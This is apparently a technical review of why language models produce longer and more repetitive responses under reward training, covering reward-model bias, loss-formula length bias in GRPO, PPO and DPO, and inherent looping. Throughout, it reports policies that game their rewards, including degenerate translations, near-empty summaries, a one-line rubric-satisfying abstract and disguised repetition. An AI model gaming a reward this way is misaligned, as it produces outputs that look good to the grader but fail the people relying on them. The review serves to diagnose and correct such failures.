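| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 502 | 513 |
| LLaMA | 0.26 | 468 | 503 |
| Alpaca | 0.18 | 513 | 689 |

These are old models, but recent papers still find the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 for a standard reward model, even though its training data had no explicit preference for length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37, including in reward models whose developers had tried to remove length bias.

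All three of Shen and colleagues' policies produced longer responses after training, as the explanation predicts, but length grew more where the correlation was weaker. Responses grew by 34% for the Alpaca policy, which had the weakest correlation, and by 2% for the BLOOMZ policy, which had the strongest. The correlation alone therefore does not determine how much length will change.

### How far a small bias can move the length

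The closed-form optimum gives the size of the drift under two assumptions. Suppose the reward for a response is αL + s, where L is its length in tokens, α is the bonus per token and s is the contribution of everything else. Suppose also that the lengths of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and are independent of s.

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), which here equals exp(αL/β) × exp(s/β). Because s is independent of length, the second factor averages to the same constant at every length and drops out. The probability of length L is therefore proportional to

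exp(−(L − μ)²/2σ² + αL/β)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(L − μ − ασ²/β)²/2σ²)

This is a normal distribution with the same variance as before and a higher mean:

rise in mean length = ασ²/β

For two normal distributions with equal variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². The change in length therefore produces a KL divergence of α²σ²/2β² nats.

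With the invented values α = 0.002, σ = 50 and β = 0.05, mean length rises by 0.002 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 100 tokens, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 2 nats. The policy's average answer is longer than about 98% of the reference model's answers.

The bias behind this shift is tiny. An answer that is 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one scores 0.2 points higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a 55% chance that a person would choose the longer answer. A developer looking at individual pairs would have trouble distinguishing this from a 50% chance.

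The formula also helps explain the puzzle in the table. The correlation between reward and length is ασ divided by the standard deviation of the reward. In the illustration ασ is 0.1, so if the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.2, yet length still rises by 100 tokens. If the reference lengths were twice as spread out, with σ = 100, the same α and β would add 400 tokens. So length can drift a lot despite a weak correlation when the starting model's answers vary widely in length or when the reward is large relative to β. This may be why the Alpaca policy's responses lengthened the most, though the three training runs could have differed in other ways.

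Real response lengths are not normally distributed, because they can't fall below zero or exceed the token limit. A reward model's bonus for length probably levels off, and training usually ends before the policy reaches the optimum. The formula is therefore best read as a guide to which quantities matter and roughly how much.

One of those quantities is the choice of reference model. In their repeated rounds of DPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy after each round, as is common. If every round reached its optimum, the answers from the policy in the illustration would grow by 100 tokens per round and be 300 tokens longer after three rounds. The policy would end each round only 2 nats from that round's reference, but after three rounds it would be 18 nats from the original model. Resetting the reference has the same effect as dividing β by the number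 of rounds, and it could explain part of the stronger bias that Zhang and colleagues saw.

With β = 0 the formula gives no finite answer, so the growth in length can stop only at the token limit or when the reward levels off. Shen and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. The mean length was 51 with β = 0.05 and 220 with no penalty, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% of the time. But a penalty does not always limit the growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO against a learned reward doubled Qwen3-8B's mean answer length on a set of hard prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

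### Text unlike the training data

A reward model can be unbiased on ordinary responses and still misjudge strange ones. In another of Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. The policy's reward again rose above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

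The training data doesn't determine how a classifier should treat such cases. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently when the inputs change, so a good score on a standard test is little guarantee of good performance on other inputs.

Very repetitive text is one such unusual input. The reward model, BLEURT, scores a translation by comparing it with a human one, and was trained on human ratings of translation systems' output. Of the 247,157 translations in that data, only 58 had more than 40% repeated 3-grams, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. The training data therefore contained almost no long, repetitive translations.

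Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English translator against BLEURT, and its average test score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. On source texts of more than 180 tokens, translations from the first 45,000 training steps with over 40% repeated 3-grams had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with under 20%. Repetition on these texts rose along with BLEURT as training continued, well past the 12% in human translations of equally long texts, even with the larger KL penalties they tried. One translation ended up repeating "and then, you know" many times.

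They calculate repetition differently from rep-3 in the previous section. For the string "a b c e d c e d c d" they count two repeats out of five 3-grams, or 40%, whereas rep-3 counts two out of eight, or 25%. They used the same count for human and machine translations, so the comparison between them is still valid.

The small difference between 42.7 and 42.3 is good evidence that BLEURT did not penalise repetition, but weaker evidence that BLEURT caused it. In the closed-form optimum, a feature that is independent of the reward stays exactly as common as in the reference model, so a reward that is independent of repetition cannot explain the rise on its own.

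At least two explanations are possible. BLEURT may in fact have rewarded repetition. Difficult passages probably produce both lower scores and more repetition. If so, equal averages across different passages would hide a bonus for repetition within the same passage. Scoring repetitive and clean translations of the same sentences would test this. Alternatively, the translator may already have tended to repeat itself on long inputs, and training may have made this worse for reasons unrelated to the score.

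Gaps in the learned reward's training data can also make answers shorter. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on the AgreeSum task, in which a summary must be faithful to every article in a group. The reward was a classifier that judged faithfulness with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long, so the data did not determine how it would score anything shorter. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs were two tokens or fewer. A nearly empty summary contains no false statements, and the classifier had not been trained to penalise it for being useless.

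A recent case has a similar result but a different cause. In *ACTG-ARL* (2025), a policy trained to write scientific abstracts to a specification produced a one-line summary that scored 8 out of 8. The rubric had a separate item for each of eight attributes, such as the research area and the organism studied, and the line mentioned or implied all of them. No item covered whether the text was a proper abstract.

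### Scores that rise when text repeats

A simple way to test whether a score penalises repetition is to add repetition to good text and score it again. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, took human-written texts and appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of each text's last 4-gram. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. For the other scores, higher is better. BARTScore is based on the probability that the language model BART gives to a text.

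| Score | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 21.81 | 15.48 | 10.70 | 8.08 |
| BARTScore, translations | −2.17 | −1.89 | −1.72 | −1.65 |
| BARTScore (faithfulness), summaries | −1.38 | −1.49 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| BLEURT, translations | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

With 30 copies attached, the text scored better than the original in every row except BLEURT. Perplexity and BARTScore improve because both average the log-probabilities of the tokens. After a phrase has occurred a few times in a row, a language model predicts the next copy with near certainty, so each further copy adds tokens with a log-probability close to zero and raises the average. Adding 120 perfectly predictable tokens to a Wikipedia passage of about 250 tokens would cut its perplexity from 21.81 to 21.81^(250/370), or about 8.0, and He and colleagues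 measured 8.08.

BLEURT did penalise the first ten copies in the test by He and colleagues, which seems inconsistent with the near-tie that Pang and colleagues found, but the two tests were quite different. He and colleagues spoiled good translations that were mostly a single sentence long, while Pang and colleagues used a smaller version of BLEURT on long passages translated by the policy. Even in the test by He and colleagues, the BLEURT score recovered nearly half of its initial drop as the number of copies rose from 10 to 30. A policy that had started to loop would therefore have scored higher by continuing to 30 copies than by stopping at ten.

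None of this involved training, but in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models against several of these scores in turn. The German-to-English model trained on BARTScore often produced only "Mallorca!" over and over, whatever the source sentence. Two such strings accounted for 278 of its 3,003 test translations.

An English-to-German translator trained with BLEURT as the reward collapsed in a different way. For 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced one of two almost identical reviews of a hotel with a good location and helpful staff. BLEURT scored this review at 0.87 even when the correct translation was "123". Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation data and suggest that BLEURT scores such reviews too highly because of the same data.

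This experiment is among the clearest evidence that the reward is the cause, because the reward was the main thing that changed. In English-to-German translation, training on either BLEURT or BARTScore drove BLEU to zero. Training the same model on BERTScore, which compares the words of two translations by meaning, left BLEU slightly higher than before. The form of the collapse also varied with the reward. A repetition ratio would flag the Mallorca loops, but the hotel reviews would stand out only in a comparison across responses.

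These were small translation models, and the scores were evaluation metrics that nobody had designed to be trained against. Evidence from current language models supports the same conclusion, but the effect is smaller. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Qwen3-4B had an n-gram repetition score of 11.51 before training. Training it against a rubric raised the score to 13.58, while training it with pairwise rewards and a gradual curriculum lowered the score to 7.52. The paper attributes the increase to judges that overlook repeated wording. The second method changed both the reward and the order of training, so it is hard to say which change helped.

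*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a model trained to write very long texts with a reward that included a learned judge of writing quality as well as terms for length and style. The model repeated passages in paraphrase or with a few words changed, which made the repetition harder to detect. It also kept using stock openings such as "Early morning..." because they reliably scored well. Since n-gram counts miss paraphrase, a repetition ratio that stays flat can't rule out this kind of reward hacking.

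A reward that does punish repetition reduces it, but doesn't necessarily make the answers better. Pang and colleagues ran a third Sudoku experiment in which 99.9% of the invalid grids in the training data had a repeated digit among the last nine numbers. The classifier learned to treat such repeats as the sign of a bad grid, and the policy avoided them in most of its answers. Of the answers without these repeats, 92.8% were still wrong.

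### Whether raters value the added content

People may prefer longer answers because they contain more, in which case the policy's longer answers are what the developers wanted. The 192-word and 160-word averages from Chatbot Arena fit this explanation as well as they fit a bias. The correlations between reward and length do too, since the longer answers in a sample may be the better ones.

Telling the two apart requires changing the length without changing the content. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to do this by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to be wordier and asking both models and people to choose between the versions. The models, a mix of reward models and general chatbots acting as judges, chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They ran the same test for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4%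 of cases. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

Those two correlations are averages over five features, so they do not measure length bias alone. The rewriting also added information as well as length. In the group's example, the rewrite of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds a mention of jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol. A rater could reasonably prefer that version for its detail or dislike it for its style.

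Raters can also favor longer answers that are worse in more important ways. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined comparisons of medical answers and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with the criteria that mattered for patient safety. A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would still be a poor guide for training.

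One result from Shen and colleagues suggests that both sides are partly right. Besides their ordinary reward model, they trained a much smaller one and added noise to its inputs so that it would learn little except length. The Alpaca policies trained on the two reward models wrote responses of almost equal length, at 689 and 684. A separate reward model, which neither policy had trained on, scored the starting model at 0.191, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model at 0.241, and the policy trained on the smaller one at 0.148. Length alone therefore did not raise the score, and the ordinary reward model must have taught the policy something besides length. The separate reward model was also learned, so its scores are not a substitute for human ratings.

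Even if raters care only about content, a reward model can learn from their choices that longer answers tend to win. That pattern predicts their choices well as long as longer answers tend to contain more useful content. But the policy can then raise its score by adding useful content or just by adding words, and adding words is usually easier. The objection is a good reason not to treat every increase in length as reward hacking, but it doesn't make the reward safe to optimise. It also hardly applies to looping, since raters don't want the same phrase repeated over and over.

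Practitioners don't always blame the reward for both symptoms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, calls repetition the classic form of reward hacking and attributes it to a reward for surface features combined with a weak KL penalty. When correct answers keep getting longer without getting better, the guide recommends keeping the reward unchanged and changing how the algorithm averages its loss over tokens.

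## The case that the training algorithm is the cause

An update rule that treats long and short responses differently can make length drift even when the reward ignores length, and improving the reward would not stop it. Verifiable rewards are the best test of this because they give no bonus for extra words. Responses still lengthen under such rewards, most famously in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace part of this growth to a division by response length in GRPO's formula.

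### GRPO's division by length

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage A, which is the response's score relative to its group. It then averages over the response's tokens, which means dividing by the length L. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, one response adds this to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's weights:

(A / L) × sum over tokens of ∇ log p(token)

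The tokens' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response, so the expression equals

(A / L) × ∇ log p(response)

GRPO divides each response's advantage, A, by its length, L, whereas the standard policy gradient, which comes from maximising the average reward, uses A itself.

Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a question, each with a probability of 25%. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after an idealised update that multiplies each one by exp(10 × A/L) and rescales them to add up to 100%.

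| Answer | A | A/L | Probability after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | 27.6% |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | 25.2% |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | 22.6% |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | 24.7% |

The short correct answer gains the most, and the long wrong answer loses very little. The mean length of wrong answers rises from 550 to 570 tokens, and the mean length of correct answers falls from 550 to 530. The overall mean barely changes, from 550 to 549. Dividing by length should therefore make wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, but that alone doesn't imply a longer average response. In a real model, all responses share the same weights, so a habit that training favours in wrong answers could also spread to correct ones.

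The effect also depends on variation in length. If the short answers had 250 tokens and the long ones 350, the per-token weights would differ by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10. The problem should therefore be worst on hard questions, where some attempts stop early and others run to the token limit.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides every response by the same constant, such as the token limit, so in the example above the mean length of correct and wrong answers would stay at 550. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

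Researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Responses lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO prevented this later growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. The researchers saw a similar contrast with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra mathematical pretraining. Under GRPO its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length, but Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

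This is good evidence that the algorithm matters, since the reward was the same in both runs. However, the early growth under Dr. GRPO must have another cause. The comparison also changed two things at once, and one of them, the division by the standard deviation, could affect length too. In a group of eight answers with four correct, GRPO's advantages are all +1 or −1, so their absolute values add up to 8. With one correct answer they add up to 5.3, or 66% as much. Without the division by the standard deviation, the total with one correct answer is only 44% of the total with four. Dr. GRPO therefore gives hard questions less relative weight, and hard questions tend to draw longer answers. *What Broke & Why* describes very hard and very easy prompts as having larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true of the rarer outcome in a group, such as a lone correct answer, which gets +2.6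 under GRPO, but the group's total is still smaller.

Some PPO implementations have the same fault as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, and all five divided the loss by response length even though PPO's formula does not. The practice predates GRPO, and Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same fixed length, so the division makes no difference.

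### Averaging over tokens in DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reached a similar diagnosis in *DAPO* after examining long responses. They report that excessively long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO gives each response equal weight regardless of length, so each token in a long response counts for less. A loop that reaches their limit of 20,480 tokens is penalized one-twentieth as much per token as a wrong answer of 1,024 tokens. This is the most direct link between the length bias and repetition, because the algorithm is least able to discourage the responses most likely to be loops.

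DAPO instead sums the terms for all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total token count. Every token in the group then has the same weight, so training discourages a repeated phrase equally in long and short wrong answers. Without this change, response length and the randomness of the model's token choices both rose in a way Yu and colleagues considered unhealthy.

They also changed how training handles responses that hit the token limit. At first they left these responses out of the update to avoid penalizing sound reasoning that was cut off. As a result, training also did nothing to discourage loops that ran to the limit. A second measure discourages some of these long responses by adding a penalty to the reward. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

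Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time while training Qwen2.5-32B, and the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30% to 50%. Leaving out truncated responses raised it from 30% to 36%, and the length penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. Averaging over tokens added only one point, to 42%. The order of the changes may have affected these gains, but Yu and colleagues valued token averaging more for stable training and healthier growth in length than for accuracy.

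### An algorithm that shortens responses

If the algorithm is the cause, a different algorithm should be able to push length the other way. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and with GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), changing only the loss function. Responses lengthened under GRPO and shrank steadily under GSPO. GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token separately, while GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response.

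They argue that correct and wrong answers have equal total weight in GRPO. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so each side has a total weight of 3.46. The pull toward short correct answers therefore roughly offsets the pull toward long wrong ones, and the researchers consider GRPO's length bias fairly minor.

GSPO upsets this balance through clipping, which stops an update from moving a probability too far. GSPO clips by dropping the entire response from the update. Training runs commonly let probabilities rise further than they can fall, 0.25% against 0.2% in these experiments, so clipping removes more wrong responses than correct ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

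The proposed fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length but leaves the clipping rule in place. With LUSPO, the vision-language model's responses stayed at a stable length, which supports the view that the division was at least part of the cause. The table compares two text models after training.

| Model | Mean length, GSPO | Mean length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
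|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division by response length shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment, but with GSPO it lengthened responses, and accuracy was higher. A developer who assumed that length bias always makes responses too long would have corrected GSPO in the wrong direction.

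The training data can outweigh the algorithm, though. Under GSPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses shrank when it trained on one set of problems and grew when it also trained on a second set that required more complex reasoning. GRPO doesn't always lengthen responses either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length under plain GRPO fell almost to zero as the model learned to answer without reasoning first. Under the paper's own method without its length penalty, responses grew without limit.

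### PPO on problems the model cannot solve

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that PPO lengthens responses when most rewards are negative. PPO uses its value network to assign an advantage to each token. A setting called λ, usually 0.95, controls how far back from the end the final result counts. Let R be the final reward minus the value network's last estimate. If those estimates change little from token to token, the last token has an advantage of about R, the one before it 0.95R, and so on. For a long response these add up to R/(1 − λ), or 20R, and averaging over L tokens gives

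average advantage ≈ 20R / L

With R = −0.5, the average advantage is −0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.001 for one of 10,000. The loss that PPO minimises is the negative of this average, so a longer failed response has a lower loss. When R is positive, a shorter response has a lower loss. Credit also fades with distance from the end of the response. A token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the last token's advantage, so the final score does little to discourage thousands of repeated tokens before that point.

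To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt received −0.5, so the reward didn't favor any length, yet responses grew longer as the loss fell. The correlation between loss and length is weak evidence that the algorithm caused the growth, because the loss formula makes loss fall whenever length rises, whatever the cause. The growth is much stronger evidence, because the reward was constant.

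The explanation depends on R staying negative. On a problem the model always fails, an accurate value network would soon predict −0.5, and R would approach zero. The pressure would then fade, so it should be strongest while the value network is still learning or when the mix of problems keeps changing.

Fatemi and colleagues reject the Dr. GRPO account because a longer response increases both the number of terms in the sum and the number that divides it. This is true of the loss's value, which barely depends on length in GRPO. But training follows the gradient, which keeps a factor of 1/L, as derived above. Their own PPO result also gets its 1/L from averaging over tokens, so the two groups disagree less than it seems. With a plain sum, as in PPO's formula, the total would be about 20R at any length.

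An alternative account of GRPO concerns the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes that token less likely, so the model is more likely to continue. But the same update lowers the probability of every earlier token in the response, which makes the alternatives at each of those positions, including stopping, more likely. We can't tell from the final token alone which effect is larger.

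GRPO behaved differently from PPO on four problems the model could not solve. All the scores in a group were equal, so every advantage was zero and only the KL penalty remained. Responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses receive a smaller penalty.

When the model could sometimes solve the problems, both algorithms shortened its responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of AIME problems with starting success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%, and in every case accuracy rose as length fell. Further PPO training on eight ordinary mathematics problems cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's mean length across four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a large gain on science questions. Accuracy on the three mathematics benchmarks fell by one to three points.

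This shortening could occur even if the algorithm had no length bias. On one benchmark, the original model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong answers averaged 11,519. With a gap that large, any method that makes correct answers more common will also tend to shorten responses.

### DPO's sum over tokens

Length can still drift in DPO, even though it has no sampling loop and no group of responses. DPO's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a tiny change at every token adds up to more in a longer response.

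Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping after each token, so its responses average about 100 tokens. In the training data, the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If the policy halves its chance of stopping, every other token becomes about 0.5% more likely. The preferred response has 100 more of these tokens, so its log-ratio rises by about 0.5 relative to the rejected one. The stopping token becomes less likely in both responses, and that change cancels. With β = 0.1, the preferred response gains 0.05 points of implicit reward relative to the rejected one, which raises its predicted chance of winning from 50% to 51.3%. Halving the chance of stopping therefore reduces the training loss slightly and doubles the average length of the policy's responses, without teaching the policy anything about quality.

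Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO substantially exploits length on both dialogue and summarisation data. They linked this to the policy producing responses outside the range of those in its training set, where the comparisons give no direct guidance.

The training algorithm explains length bias less well in DPO than in GRPO. If preferred and rejected responses had the same length, halving the chance of stopping would not reduce DPO's loss. The bias starts in the comparisons, as it does with a learned reward model, and summing log-probabilities over tokens makes that bias easy for the policy to fit. Dividing the sum by response length would break the link with the closed-form optimum, which depends on the probability of the whole response.

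### The size of the effect

The length bias in GRPO should show up mainly in wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. As Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO, its wrong answers got shorter at first and then much longer. Correct answers got slightly longer, although GRPO's division by length should have shortened them.

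In another experiment, the model was trained by a simpler method that sampled answers, sorted them with a checker and made the correct ones more likely. Response length stayed roughly constant. When the method also made wrong answers less likely, responses lengthened much as they had under GRPO. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems necessary for the growth, but it also improved accuracy on Countdown, which was 54% with correct answers alone, 66% with both kinds and 71% with GRPO. The experiment does not separate the effect of dividing by length from the other effects of learning from wrong answers.

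On easier problems the growth can be very small. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports response lengths on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Between step 100 of GRPO training and a later checkpoint, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, or 5%, while correct ones stayed at 212. The paper calls this a "length explosion". Its GRPO models scored between 81% and 89% on the full test set, so each wrong-answer average probably comes from only ten to twenty responses, and a difference of 14 tokens could easily be chance. The comparison also leaves out any change during the first 100 steps. Still, the formula predicts a small effect for short answers of similar length.

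In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this less directly, on harder problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones, then repeated both runs with the length bias removed. Removing the bias did not change their main conclusions about accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model trained on wrong answers scored 35.0% with standard GRPO and 33.2% without the bias, while the one trained on correct answers scored 34.0% and 33.7%.

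They also measured how much accuracy each model lost when responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, which roughly indicates how much the model relied on longer responses.

| Training | Loss on AIME 2024, standard | Loss on AIME 2024, corrected | Loss on AMC 2023, standard | Loss on AMC 2023, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 5.3 points | 4.9 points | 4.8 points | 4.2 points |
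| Correct answers only | 3.8 points | 3.7 points | 2.4 points | 2.6 points |

With standard GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers lost 1.5 points more accuracy on AIME and 2.4 more on AMC under the limit. After the correction for GRPO's division by length, 70% to 80% of this difference remained, which suggests that training on wrong answers made the model more dependent on long responses mostly for other reasons. However, the changes are small, and even scores averaged over 64 runs of one model varied by up to 0.8 points on AIME.

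## The case that the model's own tendency to loop is the cause

Language models looped before anyone trained them on rewards, and models trained only to predict text still do. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave one such model, Pythia-1.4B, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. With greedy decoding, it fell into repetition 82% of the time. Neither a reward nor a reinforcement-learning algorithm can explain those loops. A policy that loops after reward training may therefore have inherited the tendency from its starting model.

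A reward that doesn't depend on repetition leaves loops exactly as common in the closed-form optimum as they were in the reference model. So a loop rate of 5% after training is evidence of a learned exploit only if the rate was lower before.

### How one repetition leads to the next

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described a positive feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured this self-reinforcement in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles.

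Their example is the text "I love oranges. I love". The words "I love" appeared earlier, followed by "oranges". Names and set phrases recur in ordinary writing, so repeating what followed last time is often correct, and the model gives "oranges" a higher probability than it did the first time. Once it has written "oranges" again, the text contains two examples of the same continuation, and the probability of a third rises further.

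Xu and colleagues tested how repetition affects a model's predictions, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. They repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability it gave to every token. In the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first, even in the random strings. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off.

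The effect was strongest for sentences that the model initially assigned a high probability. Sentences from Wikipedia and books reached a high probability after only a few copies, while the probability of random strings rose more slowly. Greedy decoding tends to produce likely sentences, so it also tends to produce those whose probability increases most with repetition. Imitation of the training text is a poor explanation for such loops, since only about 0.02% of the sentences in that text repeated the one before.

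Small increases in the probability of repeating each token make a loop last much longer. Suppose a looping sentence has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a 99% chance of continuing the loop. The whole sentence then has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of repeating, and the loop runs for another 4.5 copies on average. At 99.9% per token it runs for about 50 more copies, and at 99.99% for about 500. Random sampling can therefore prevent many loops from starting but still fail to end a well-established one.

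### What starts a loop

Self-reinforcement can begin only after a first repetition. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace that first repetition to the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, divided them into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold.

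They also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sets of instructions and answers. The table shows rep-2 for the data and the model's output.

| Fine-tuning data | Rep-2 of the data | Rep-2 of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia-based instructions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia-based instructions | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The datasets differ in subject and style as well as in repetition, so this comparison can't show that repetition in the data was the cause. In a more convincing experiment, they kept the training text the same but randomly hid repeated n-grams from the model's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier tokens. This gave the model less opportunity to learn copying, and its output became substantially less repetitive. Making models larger helped only up to a point. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply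 up to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

Uncertainty may also cause models to loop. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue lists that were longer than the facts allowed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. Small Pythia models tended to repeat earlier answers, while larger ones invented new ones. More pretraining and instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good answers) also shifted models from repetition towards invention. Within a single response, even the strongest models tended to move from correct answers to invented ones and then to repetition.

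Ivgi and colleagues regard repetition as the simplest of several behaviors a model falls back on when it is uncertain how to continue. If they are right, a fall in the repetition ratio during training is not always an improvement. In their tests, random sampling reduced repetition but increased invented facts, which are harder to notice than loops.

Loops that look the same can also arise in different ways inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon compared natural loops with loops of the same text, which they induced by showing the model the passage twice. In the natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start, but in the induced loops the probability began low and then climbed steeply. Some attention heads contributed strongly to only one kind of loop. Two heads contributed to both, but their contribution peaked later in natural loops, after the text already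 contained two copies. This suggests that a natural loop can start through a different mechanism and then continue through the ordinary copying mechanism.

### Looping in reasoning models

By 2023 looping had become less common in chat models, but it returned with models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and zero means greedy decoding. They counted a response as looping if any run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

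All nine models looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. The table shows six of them at temperature zero. Five are students, which were trained to imitate text written by a stronger teacher model, a method called distillation.

| Model | Teacher | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
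| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | – | 4% |

Smaller models looped more, and the OpenThinker students looped more than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, had a looping rate of 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest. Rewards do not easily explain these results, because the students learned by imitation, while QwQ-32B, which looped least, had gone through reinforcement learning. However, QwQ-32B is also much larger than its students, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning reduces looping.

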